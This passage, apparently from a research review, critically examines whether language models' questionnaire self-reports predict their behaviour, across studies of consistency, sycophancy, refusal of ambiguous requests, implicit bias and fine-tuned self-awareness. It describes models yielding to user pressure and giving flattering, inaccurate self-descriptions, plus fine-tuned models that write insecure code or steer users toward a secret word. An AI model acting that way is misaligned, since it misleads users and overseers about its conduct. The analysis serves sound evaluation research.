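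The Llama systems behaved fairly similarly when they repeated a task but not when they moved to another. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that these systems have no stable strategy across tasks. However, two attempts at one problem share the same code and difficulty, and an agent that sensibly adapted its approach to each problem would produce this pattern too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less consistent within tasks than across them. That would be very unlikely if both figures covered the same runs with equal weight, but the within-task figure covers only the 60 problems with at least three attempts, so the two aren't directly comparable.

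The tenfold gap between Llama and the other systems also depends on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly instead of their contributions to the prediction, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the proprietary models no longer ranked ahead. The predictor was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.69 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. All the Llama systems ran in the same harness, SWE-agent, so the harness could account for some of the gap.

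*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it ran four models (a Claude model, GPT-5, a Gemini model and a Llama model) in the same harness on 50 coding problems, five times each. Claude varied least from run to run, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama. The order was the same on a question-answering test. Two rankings of four models would match by chance once in 24 times, so this is suggestive evidence that variability is a stable property of a model.

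Even with a high BCM, runs can differ in important ways, because the 12 features count searches, edits and tests without recording what the agent searched for or edited. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them, on the hypothesis that the sequence is much more repeatable. For example, two runs could search, edit and test in the same order but change different files.

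### Temperament profiles of ten small models

Purpose-built tests can also score what a model does instead of what it says about itself. In April 2026, Jeong (2026) used one such test, the Model Temperament Index (*MTI*), on ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, EXAONE 3.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Phi-4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 8B, SmolLM2, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, with and without assistant training. The table shows how two of the models scored on the index's four axes.

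| Axis | Example of a test | Gemma 2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | Ask how to reduce staff turnover, in two different wordings | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Compliance | Ask whether remote work is more productive, then dispute the answer for five turns | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sociality | Ask how to shorten a project, with and without mentioning that the team is exhausted | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Resilience | Ask for an analysis based on the false claim that Seoul is no longer South Korea's capital | 0.97 | 0.92 |

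Gemma 2 gave up its opinion on every topic and Qwen3 on none, although they scored much the same on the other axes.

Tests on the same axis didn't always agree. On the compliance axis, following formatting rules had a correlation of 0.002 with yielding to pressure across the nine models trained as assistants. On the resilience axis, handling complex questions correlated at −0.481 with resisting false claims. Jeong takes the first result to mean that the two kinds of compliance are fully independent, but with nine models the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.66 and 0.66. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that the four axes are largely independent.

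The scores also measure less than the names of the axes suggest. The published reactivity scores match the models' differences in answer length almost exactly, so they don't reflect how much the content changed. The sociality scores are based on counts of words such as "team" and "morale", which appear in the sentence that Jeong adds to the emotional version of the prompt, so a model that repeats the user's words would look more sociable. Jeong also had trust game results for four of the models. Qwen3 had the highest sociality score of the four but cooperated least.

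Jeong reports no retest. Repeating the same prompts would have added little, since all the tests used a temperature of zero, but a second set of topics would show whether Gemma 2 gives way as readily on new questions. Every model also ran with its default system prompt and no custom instructions. Jeong defines an agent as a model plus its configuration, and accepts that a new system prompt creates a different agent, possibly with a different profile. By that definition, the study measured one agent per model. It did not test whether Gemma 2 would still give way more than Qwen3 if a company told both to act as strict reviewers, or gave them tools and a record of earlier conversations.

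## Whether broad personality questionnaires predict behavior

Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than recording what it does in thousands of tasks. Using the questionnaire as a substitute assumes that the model answers consistently, that consistent answers reflect a trait, and that the trait governs behavior. For example, if a model keeps agreeing that it is considerate and kind, we infer that it is agreeable and expect it to give way to users more than other models do.

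Each step can fail separately. Steady answers may come from response bias, which accounted for most of the differences between models in Meyer and colleagues' data. A model may also have a real tendency to describe itself in a certain way, without that tendency affecting anything else it does. A questionnaire's failure to predict behavior doesn't by itself show which step failed.

### Steadier answers after instruction tuning

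In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first compared six base models, which are trained only to continue text, with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to act as assistants. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself in pursuit of a goal. It answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

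The instruction-tuned models' scores varied significantly less than the base models' on every trait except agreeableness. The size of the drop is unclear because the paper's introduction gives 40 percent for the Big Five and 45 percent for self-regulation, but one caption gives 60 to 66 percent. Scores on different traits were also more consistent with each other after tuning. For example, self-regulation fell as neuroticism rose in the tuned models, as it does in people, while the base models showed no reliable link between the two.

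Instruction tuning therefore makes the first step more secure, but it does little for the second. A model that has learned how a good assistant should describe itself will give a steady and coherent description whether or not it is accurate. The tuned models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did, which are all flattering changes. (The paper translates these results into differences of up to 1.5 standard deviations, but it takes those figures from the coefficients of a logistic regression, which measure something else.)

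### Four kinds of task

Han and colleagues then tested whether self-reports predict behavior in 12 instruction-tuned models: the six small ones plus Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They used four kinds of task adapted from psychology.

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. A model is told how many of 32 face-down cards win points and how many lose them, then chooses how many to turn over. A losing card ends the game. In people, extraversion is associated with more risk-taking and agreeableness with less.

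The second task adapts the implicit-association test, which is designed to detect social stereotypes. The model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two groups, such as Black and White. Its score depends on whether it assigns the pleasant words to one group and the unpleasant words to the other.

The third task measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then receives its answer again and gives a second rating. Half of the questions include invented people or things. The task produces two scores, one for overconfidence and one for the difference between the two ratings.

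In the last task, the model answers "yes" or "no" to a moral dilemma and then receives the same dilemma with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Changing its answer counts as sycophancy.

About 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task score were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Han and colleagues conclude that self-reports rarely predict what models do.

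Some of the tasks are poor tests of the trait. The instructions for the card task were to maximize points, so it has a best answer. If 31 cards win 10 points each and one loses 250, turning over six cards gives the highest average score, and a seventh adds nothing. A model that calculates this will choose six, however extraverted it rates itself. In the moral dilemmas, a model that always answers "no" will look independent, because it never changes its answer.

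### Correlations within each model

The statistical method is a more serious problem. Han and colleagues got the figures of 24 and 52 percent by fitting regressions separately to each model's repeated runs, which tests whether a model is more sycophantic in the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. The human findings concern differences between people, and a correlation across individuals can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each individual.

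The design also left little to connect the two measures within one model. The questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations, so the answers in one could not influence the behavior in the other. The conversations shared a system prompt and a temperature, but the regressions adjust for both. We would therefore expect a result near 50 percent even if self-reports perfectly predicted which of the 12 models was most sycophantic. The 24 percent is well above the 5 percent expected by chance, which suggests the prompts or temperatures had some effect that the adjustment missed.

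For Qwen3 235B, 23 of the 28 links between traits and behavior for which human studies give a clear direction ran in that direction. That is 82 percent, compared with 68 percent for GPT-4o, 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Qwen3 235B was the only model whose confidence interval excluded 50 percent. If the links were independent, so many matches would be very unlikely by chance, even for the best of 12 models. But the links all use the same six trait scores, so one accidental pattern could produce many matches. A second set of runs would show whether Qwen3 235B's result is repeatable.

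Han and colleagues also ran regressions on groups of models, which do include differences between models, but the results were inconsistent too. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the six small models and more sycophancy in the six large ones. With so few models in each group, this is weak evidence either way.

*The Personality Illusion* also appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The summary published there covers 18 models, the same number as the 2025 version, and keeps its main conclusions. According to the summary, persona prompts affect behavior much less than they affect self-reports.

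### Traits written for language models

Another objection is that human traits are the wrong terms for describing models. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of the six. If "extraversion" doesn't describe any way in which models differ, a model's extraversion score can't predict its behavior, but its answers to better questions might. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) adds that broad traits predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people.

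Contreras (June 2026) tested this objection in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He derived five factors from the answers and measured them with the 100 items that fitted them best.

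To measure behavior, he gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, producing 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these on the same five factors. Three language models each rated all the responses except those from their own developer's models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | How a high-scoring model describes itself | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
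|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and organizes its answers | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Keeps to the request and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Gives original and confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of help | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

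People and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below the average model on guardedness in its self-report, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average in its self-report, but people rated it far above average.

Noise in the human ratings limits how high these correlations could be. Contreras estimated the reliability of the models' average ratings at 0.31 to 0.62, depending on the factor. After he corrected for noise in both measures, four of the five correlations with self-report were still between −0.18 and 0.26, while the one for verbosity rose to 0.71. Self-report failed most clearly for guardedness, because people rated that factor most reliably and its uncorrected correlation with self-report was still negative.

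With 25 models, the correlations for individual traits are less certain than their average. Only the 95 percent confidence intervals for deference and guardedness exclude 0.30, Mischel's rough ceiling for people. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so even this exception may be due to chance. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). It was somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35), which is closer to what the items describe.

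Models' self-reports on this instrument were stable across runs but didn't predict their self-reports in a different format. When a model answered the same items again, its factor scores had correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. Of the 300 items, 60 described a situation and offered four possible actions. Models' scores on these had an average correlation of −0.07 with their scores on direct statements about the same tendencies.

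Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so a developer who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have thought it worked. The difference between the correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for testing several factors. One possible explanation is that models have learned similar ideas of a good assistant and apply them both when they describe themselves and when they rate others.

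Contreras argues that human vocabulary can no longer explain the gap, because the items describe chatbot behavior. The argument is persuasive for guardedness, a difference that observers can see and the questionnaire addresses directly. It is less persuasive for the broad factors, because he grouped the items by how models answered them, not by which behaviors occurred together. The responsiveness factor combines items from 11 of his 12 original topics, and these items may go together in how a model describes itself but not in how it behaves.

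### Answers to real questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also tested the second step, by comparing questionnaire results with the answers that models tend to give users. The study covered eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, and measured the Big Five and ten basic values, such as security and power.

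The researchers measure behavior with 104 real questions, each with five prepared answers. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each answer was to their own thinking and had also completed personality and values questionnaires. If agreeable people tended to identify with an answer, the researchers tagged it as agreeable. The more likely a model is to generate the answers with this tag, the higher its agreeableness score.

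The researchers ranked each model's traits from strongest to weakest under each method and compared the rankings. Two Big Five questionnaires of different lengths gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.77. The rankings from the prepared answers correlated with those from the two questionnaires at only 0.26 and 0.11. For values, the rankings from two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other, and at 0.31 and 0.28 with those from the prepared answers.

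The way answers are scored probably lowers these correlations. The scores average the log probabilities of whole answers, and longer answers are usually less probable because they have more tokens. If the answers tagged as conscientious are longer than those tagged as open, a model will score lower on conscientiousness than on openness regardless of its dispositions. Using the average per token changed some correlations but left the gap significant. Per-token scores are still hard to compare across traits, because different traits are measured with different questions and some questions have more predictable answers than others. Comparing each answer only with the other four answers to the same question would remove much of this problem.

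Song and colleagues also examined why the questionnaires look so consistent. Across the eight models, the trait an item measured explained 49 percent of the variance in Big Five item scores, compared with 9 percent by chance. The models could also usually identify which trait an item measured. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average recognition score was 0.83 for the longer Big Five questionnaire and 0.09 for the prepared answers.

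The researchers then rewrote the items to make the trait less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variance that the trait explained fell from 49 to 24 percent for the Big Five and from 53 to 43 percent for values, though the change for values is less certain (p = 0.08).

This suggests that models answer consistently partly because they recognize the trait and give the same response whenever it comes up. Recognition doesn't make a self-report false, since a talkative person also knows what a question about talking measures. The rewritten items may also be narrower than the originals, because a person can be talkative without outlasting everyone else. But consistency that depends so much on obvious wording is poor evidence of a trait that would affect a model's behavior in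 other conversations.

### The size of a gap and the order of models

The correlations that Song and colleagues calculated compare traits within one model. Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether the one with higher self-reported caution also behaves more cautiously. Two studies from 2026 show how easy it is to confuse comparisons within a model with comparisons between models.

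*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao et al., 2026) contains 11 short situations, each designed to reveal one part of a Big Five trait, such as anxiety or trust. A model or person chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 turns the choice and explanation into a score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues first tested the situations on groups of 47 or 94 people and revised or replaced any whose scores didn't correlate with the people's questionnaire answers. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, but selecting situations this way probably inflated them.

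For each of 14 models, they measured the gap between self-report and behavior as

G = average of (K − D)² over the five traits

where K is the self-reported score and D is the score for decisions, averaged over three runs of the calculation. The gap was 0.445 for people and larger for 11 of the 14 models, with a maximum of 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5. Most models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested. GLM-5, for example, had a self-reported neuroticism of 1.08 and a decision score of 3.39.

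A questionnaire can be useful for prediction even when the gap is large. If every model understated its neuroticism by exactly two points, self-reports would still rank the models correctly. A small gap can be just as misleading. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, at 0.189, largely because it stayed near the middle of the scale in both tests.

A more direct test of prediction is to correlate the published averages for self-report and decisions across the 14 models. The correlation is 0.45 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for openness, −0.10 for agreeableness, −0.17 for extraversion and −0.42 for neuroticism, with an average of about −0.03. With only 14 models, each correlation is very uncertain, but together they give no sign that a model's self-report predicts how its decisions compare with those of other models. The situations were chosen because they match people's self-reports, so an obvious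 mismatch between trait and task is unlikely to explain this result, though the situations may measure something different in models.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined values instead of Big Five traits. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, completed a values questionnaire and chose between actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. Each question offered four actions, each representing a different value. Across ten values, the correlation between stated and chosen profiles was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action in both groups.

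The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. The figure of 0.32 is therefore close to a single comparison of ten values repeated across ten models, and its difference from the human figure means very little. The similarity also leaves almost no differences between the models' choices for a questionnaire to predict. Even if one model rates security higher than another, both recommend nearly the same actions.

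The people's averaged choices also correlated at 0.99 with the models'. One explanation is that some of the actions were better advice. If the action representing power is usually a bad way to treat a colleague, both people and models will avoid it regardless of how they rate power in general. Individual people differed much more, with correlations between −0.79 and 0.98. Part of that spread is noise, because each person answered about 107 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000 under five versions of the prompt.

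### Prompts that change both answers and behavior

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the main case for questionnaires in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a 2023 preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They argue that a test score is meaningful only if researchers establish both its reliability and its construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is intended to measure. According to Contreras's summary, they gave 18 models more than half a million questionnaire items. Scores from the largest instruction-tuned models correlated with established measures at about 0.80 to 0.90. Persona prompts that changed a model's questionnaire scores also produced the expected changes in the text it wrote.

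Questionnaires can detect whether a model has adopted a described personality. The model's scores changed together with the text it wrote, so the questionnaire measured more than a habit of choosing high numbers. The paper also notes that different methods don't always agree in people. For example, questionnaires and structured interviews can give different results when assessing personality disorders.

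But results with persona prompts don't show that a model's default answers predict its default behavior. Suppose that, without a persona, model A rates its extraversion at 4 out of 5 and asks users a friendly personal question in 20 percent of conversations, while model B rates its extraversion at 2 and asks such a question in 40 percent. Telling either model to act very outgoing raises its rating to 5 and its question rate to 80 percent, and telling it to act very shy lowers them to 1 and 5 percent. Self-report and behavior rise and fall together within each model, even though model A, which rates itself as more extraverted by default, asks friendly questions less often by default.

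The persona prompt shapes both the model's questionnaire answers and the text it writes, so the two can match without either depending on a trait the model had before the prompt. Similarly, an actor could fill in a questionnaire as Hamlet and then improvise a scene in character, but the match wouldn't show whether the actor's own answers predict how he behaves at home.

The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from one of the best-known results in *The Personality Illusion*. Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable persona and found a large change in self-reported agreeableness but almost none in sycophancy. Their regression predicted the persona from a score. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 50 (a coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy raised the odds by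 3 percent (a coefficient of 0.03). A persona designed to increase self-regulation also changed self-reports without significantly affecting the card task.

The coefficient for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across three ways of writing the persona, and the largest effects were clearly significant. The expectation that agreeable people are more sycophantic is also doubtful. Han and colleagues support it with a study of agreeableness and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, but a kind person can still disagree with a friend about a moral dilemma. Because the models were given a persona, the experiment also cannot show whether their default self-reports predict their default sycophancy.

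Personas had a clearer effect on behavior when the task matched the persona closely. Yang and colleagues told models to act as characters who scored either 4 or 2 on a trait. For 12 of the 14 models, decisions were further from the target score than self-reports were, but the average distances, calculated from the published figures, were 0.59 points for decisions and 0.44 for self-reports. A model whose decisions stayed at 3 would miss both targets by a full point, so the decisions moved toward the persona. Some of that movement may come from how the models explained their choices, because GPT-5.4 scored the explanation along with the number.

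Huang and colleagues also found that models could follow an assigned value. When asked which action best represented a value, four models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who strongly held the value. The largest average drop was 3.9 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and colleagues describe this as resistance to role-play, but some of the drop may reflect accurate role-play, because a person who cares strongly about security doesn't choose the safest action every time.

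In contrast, Song and colleagues described a character only by a demographic fact, such as being over 80 or politically left-wing, and left the model to infer the character's values. On one questionnaire, the models' values shifted much as real demographic groups' values do, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. The probabilities of the prepared answers showed no such pattern, with an average of −0.03. This comparison avoids much of the problem with answer length because it measures how the probabilities of the same answers change. A researcher who wants to simulate older voters could therefore get plausible questionnaire results from a model that doesn't answer ordinary questions as older voters would.

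## When specific statements of intention predict behavior

Broad traits predict single acts poorly, even in people. Asking someone whether they intend to go running tomorrow morning usually tells us more about whether they will than knowing that they are conscientious. Big Five questionnaires may therefore fail to predict what models do because the questions are too broad, and not because of anything peculiar to models.

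In the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior (1991), an intention leads to an act, and three things shape the intention: the person's attitude to the act (whether it seems worthwhile), the subjective norm (whether others expect it) and perceived behavioral control (whether the person feels able to do it). Questionnaires based on the theory measure specific intentions by naming a particular act, its target, the situation and the time.

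In June 2026, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues applied the theory to 11 language models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They cite a correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and their behavior, while the correlation for broad traits is rarely above about 0.20.

In one of their intention items, a model rates how strongly it agrees that it intends to follow a loss-averse strategy throughout the next 20 rounds of a card game. That item describes what the model is about to do. In a Big Five item, the model rates only whether it is someone who "worries a lot", and we have to guess how worrying affects card games. Contreras's items about chatbot habits, which also failed to predict behavior, fall between the two because they describe things that chatbots do, but not a specific act in a specific situation.

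### One conversation or two

Kocielnik and colleagues used the same four kinds of task as *The Personality Illusion*: a card game, moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees, confidence ratings for factual answers, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Phi-4 and Mistral Large.

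Each model ran under 27 settings, combining three temperatures, three random seeds and three short system prompts. In each setting, it rated two contrasting strategies for the task, such as playing the card game cautiously or boldly. This gave 54 pairs of self-report and behavior per model and task. The behavior score measured how well the model's behavior matched the strategy it had rated. The researchers correlated self-report with behavior within each model and averaged the results.

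In one version, the model answered the questionnaire and then did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did them in separate conversations with the same settings. Neither version included an instruction to act on the answers. The table gives the average correlations between the model's ratings and its behavior, using ratings of attitude for the honesty task and of intention for the other tasks. The last column gives the correlation between behavior in the two versions.

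| Task | Strategies the model rated | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior across the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Loss-averse or gain-seeking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy | Independent judgment or deferring when uncertain | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Honesty | Calibrated confidence or stable confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
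| Implicit bias | Unbiased or fast, intuitive sorting | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the same conversation, ratings of intention, attitude, norms and control had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the first three tasks. The researchers treat these tasks as volitional, meaning that a model could choose how to act, and regard implicit bias as largely outside deliberate control. The best Big Five trait for each of the three tasks correlated with behavior at only 0.06 or 0.07.

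Separating the conversations removed the link between stated intentions and behavior for sycophancy and weakened it for honesty. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation, at 0.65 and 0.66. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

Kocielnik and colleagues then replaced the 27 settings with 30 personas, including a makeup artist and a former Olympic discus thrower. Self-reports became more repeatable between conversations, with the correlation for intention rising from 0.53 to 0.67. But the personas did not produce a link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lacked one. Across separate conversations, the correlation between self-report and behavior reached only 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty. The researchers had chosen the personas for the variety of their descriptions, so the makeup artist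 and the discus thrower may not differ in how readily they defer to a user. Personas written to differ in deference would be a stronger test.

### A common cause or a visible questionnaire

A link between what a model says and what it does has two main explanations. One is a common cause, in which training shapes both the model's answers about itself and its behavior. The other is priming, in which the questionnaire is still in the conversation when the model starts the task and influences what it does.

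The link between stated intentions and behavior should persist in a new conversation if training is the common cause of both, because the training is the same in either conversation. If priming is responsible, the link should disappear, and the behavior should depend on whether the model has just seen a questionnaire.

The sycophancy results fit the priming account well. Models almost never changed their answer to match the user's after rating independent judgment, but they did so 43 percent of the time after rating deference and 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire. In the card game, models turned over an average of 8.1 cards after rating the cautious strategy, 18.9 after rating the bold one and 8.9 with no questionnaire.

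The questions seem to affect behavior more than the models' answers do. On the sycophancy task, switching the strategy changed models' ratings of attitude by an average of 0.92 standard deviations but changed their behavior by 7.5. A model could rate the two strategies almost equally and still act very differently after each. This could be tested by keeping the questions in the conversation but replacing the model's answers with the opposite ones. If behavior stayed the same, the stated intention would have had little effect on it.

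Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention any strategy, changed what models did. After answering it, they gave way to the user in 17 percent of dilemmas instead of 55 percent, and turned over 13.2 cards instead of 8.9. An evaluator who gives a personality questionnaire before a sycophancy test in the same conversation could badly underestimate how often the model gives way in ordinary use.

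Priming can't fully explain the correlation between self-reports and behavior. Llama 3.3 70B's overall correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.66 when the questionnaire was no longer visible, and the link for honesty mostly remained. But the 11 models' average correlation of 0.53 for honesty in separate conversations comes mainly from Llama 3.3 70B (0.97), Qwen3 235B (0.95) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.86). Seven of the other eight had correlations of 0.15 or lower. So if a common cause links honesty to self-report, it does so in only a few of these models.

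### How two strategies can create a correlation

The correlations also depend heavily on including both strategies. Suppose a model rates independent judgment 6 out of 7 and deference 3 out of 7 in all 27 settings, and in each it keeps its own answer in 90 percent of dilemmas. Its behavior then scores 90 percent for independence and 10 percent for deference. The 54 pairs of ratings and behavior scores contain only two different points, so the correlation is 1. If the model deferred in 90 percent of dilemmas instead, the correlation would be −1. Neither correlation shows whether the model defers less in settings where it states a stronger intention to be independent.

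In the published plots for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias, the results roughly form two separate clusters, one for each strategy. The card game was the only task in which ratings and behavior also rose together within a cluster. The confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.43 around the average of 0.40 is therefore much too narrow, because it was calculated as if all 54 pairs were independent.

As a check, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted a model's rating of one strategy from its rating of the other in each setting, did the same for its behavior, and correlated the two differences across all models and settings. The correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game and fell from 0.47 to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check doesn't work for honesty, because a model's confidence can be both calibrated and stable. The card game therefore shows the most convincing link between intention and behavior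 in one conversation, although it had the weakest correlation of the three volitional tasks in the main analysis.

The two strategies also affect the last column of the table. In the separate conversations, the models did each task without a named strategy, and the researchers appear to have scored the same behavior against both strategies. In the same conversation, the average model's behavior fitted independence at 100 percent and deference at 43 percent. In a fresh conversation, the figures were 45 and 55 percent, so deference fitted better. Qwen3 235B's correlation of −0.96 between the two versions probably means it switched from mostly independent to mostly deferential, not that each setting had the opposite effect. Likewise, the 0.98 for implicit bias probably means models kept stereotyping at a similar, high rate.

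This makes the comparison with the Big Five less fair than it looks. The Big Five questionnaire mentioned no strategy, so a model's scores could vary only with the temperature, seed and system prompt. That variation was nearly all noise, since scores from two conversations with the same settings correlated at only 0.01 to 0.10, depending on the trait. Scores that noisy can't predict behavior. When personas made openness scores more repeatable (0.61), their correlation with risk-taking in the card game rose to 0.21 in the same conversation, compared with 0.13 for intention. Kocielnik and colleagues reply that naming the behavior is the advantage they wanted to test. That is reasonable for choosing a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that models lack broad traits.

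The human figure of 0.47 is also hard to compare with the model figure of 0.40, because the human figure compares different people, while the model figure compares ratings and behavior within one model. The study provides little evidence about differences between models. In the separate conversations, the estimated effect across models is 0.00 for three of the four tasks, but the scoring would force that result if each model's fit to independence and fit to deference add up to 100 percent, since every model would then average 50 percent.

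The same-conversation results allow some comparison between models, and one result favors the Big Five. Models with higher average neuroticism turned over fewer cards, as the theory of the trait predicts, with a standardized slope of 0.63 compared with 0.24 for intention. But this is one large slope out of 15, based on 11 models, so it isn't strong evidence.

### Why the implicit-bias result is negative

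On the word-sorting test, models that state stronger intentions to be unbiased seem to end up more biased (correlation −0.59). Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with compensatory effort in people, where trying to suppress a bias can leave it in place or even strengthen it. They suggest that safety training teaches models to state anti-bias intentions without removing the stereotyped associations they learned earlier. The negative correlation was strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 for Haiku 4.5 and −0.95 for 3.7 Sonnet) and close to zero in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

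The use of two strategies could explain the negative correlation more simply. Suppose a model strongly endorses unbiased sorting and only weakly endorses fast, intuitive sorting, but assigns nearly every word according to the stereotype regardless of what it said. Its behavior will match the strategy it endorsed less strongly, so the correlation will be strongly negative even if its intention has no effect on its bias. When the researchers correlated the differences between strategies, the result was only 0.16, which supports this explanation more than a strong backfiring effect.

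The mismatch still matters, because a company that relied on these models' stated intentions would wrongly conclude that they sort words fairly. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the stated intention and the bias must share an origin in training, because the negative correlation between them persists across separate conversations. But this is weak evidence of a common cause, since two habits that hardly vary will both persist across conversations whether or not they are connected.

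### Models that describe what they were trained to do

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, allows a cleaner test because researchers know what caused the behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The training examples never labeled an option as risky or safe (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*). A model asked afterward about its attitude to lotteries described itself as "risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

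Later work repeated this result on other models. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B by making a very small change to a single layer. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety and how it would rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100, and all of its answers matched the training. Models described other behaviors less accurately. A Qwen model that learned to write insecure code described its code accurately in 85 percent of answers. A larger Gemma model, trained to steer users into saying a secret word, identified the word in 66 percent of answers when it was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring".

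Priming by a visible questionnaire can't explain these results, because nothing in the conversation showed the model its earlier choices. Wang and colleagues found something close to a common cause of choices and self-descriptions inside Gemma 3 12B. Adding a single direction, learned only from examples of choices, to the model's activations was enough to make it describe itself correctly as risky or safe. For a model trained to be safe, the words most closely related to such a direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

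It is less clear whether the self-descriptions reflect self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes them to the model's privileged access to its own internal workings. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning pushes the model toward a general concept, such as risk, which then affects everything related to it. Such a model might answer "risk" because the concept had become more prominent, without detecting anything about its own choices. If it also called a stranger risk-seeking, its self-description would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

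The effect is at least specific to the behavior. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied directions learned from insecure code to the questions about risk, only 10 or 11 percent of answers were risk-seeking, so the directions had not simply made the model more likely to report any bad trait.

The findings of *Self-Interpretability* (2025) are harder to explain by a single broad concept. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between apartments, loans and vacations according to randomly generated weights, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models could report these weights accurately. Further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the fine-tuning had not covered.

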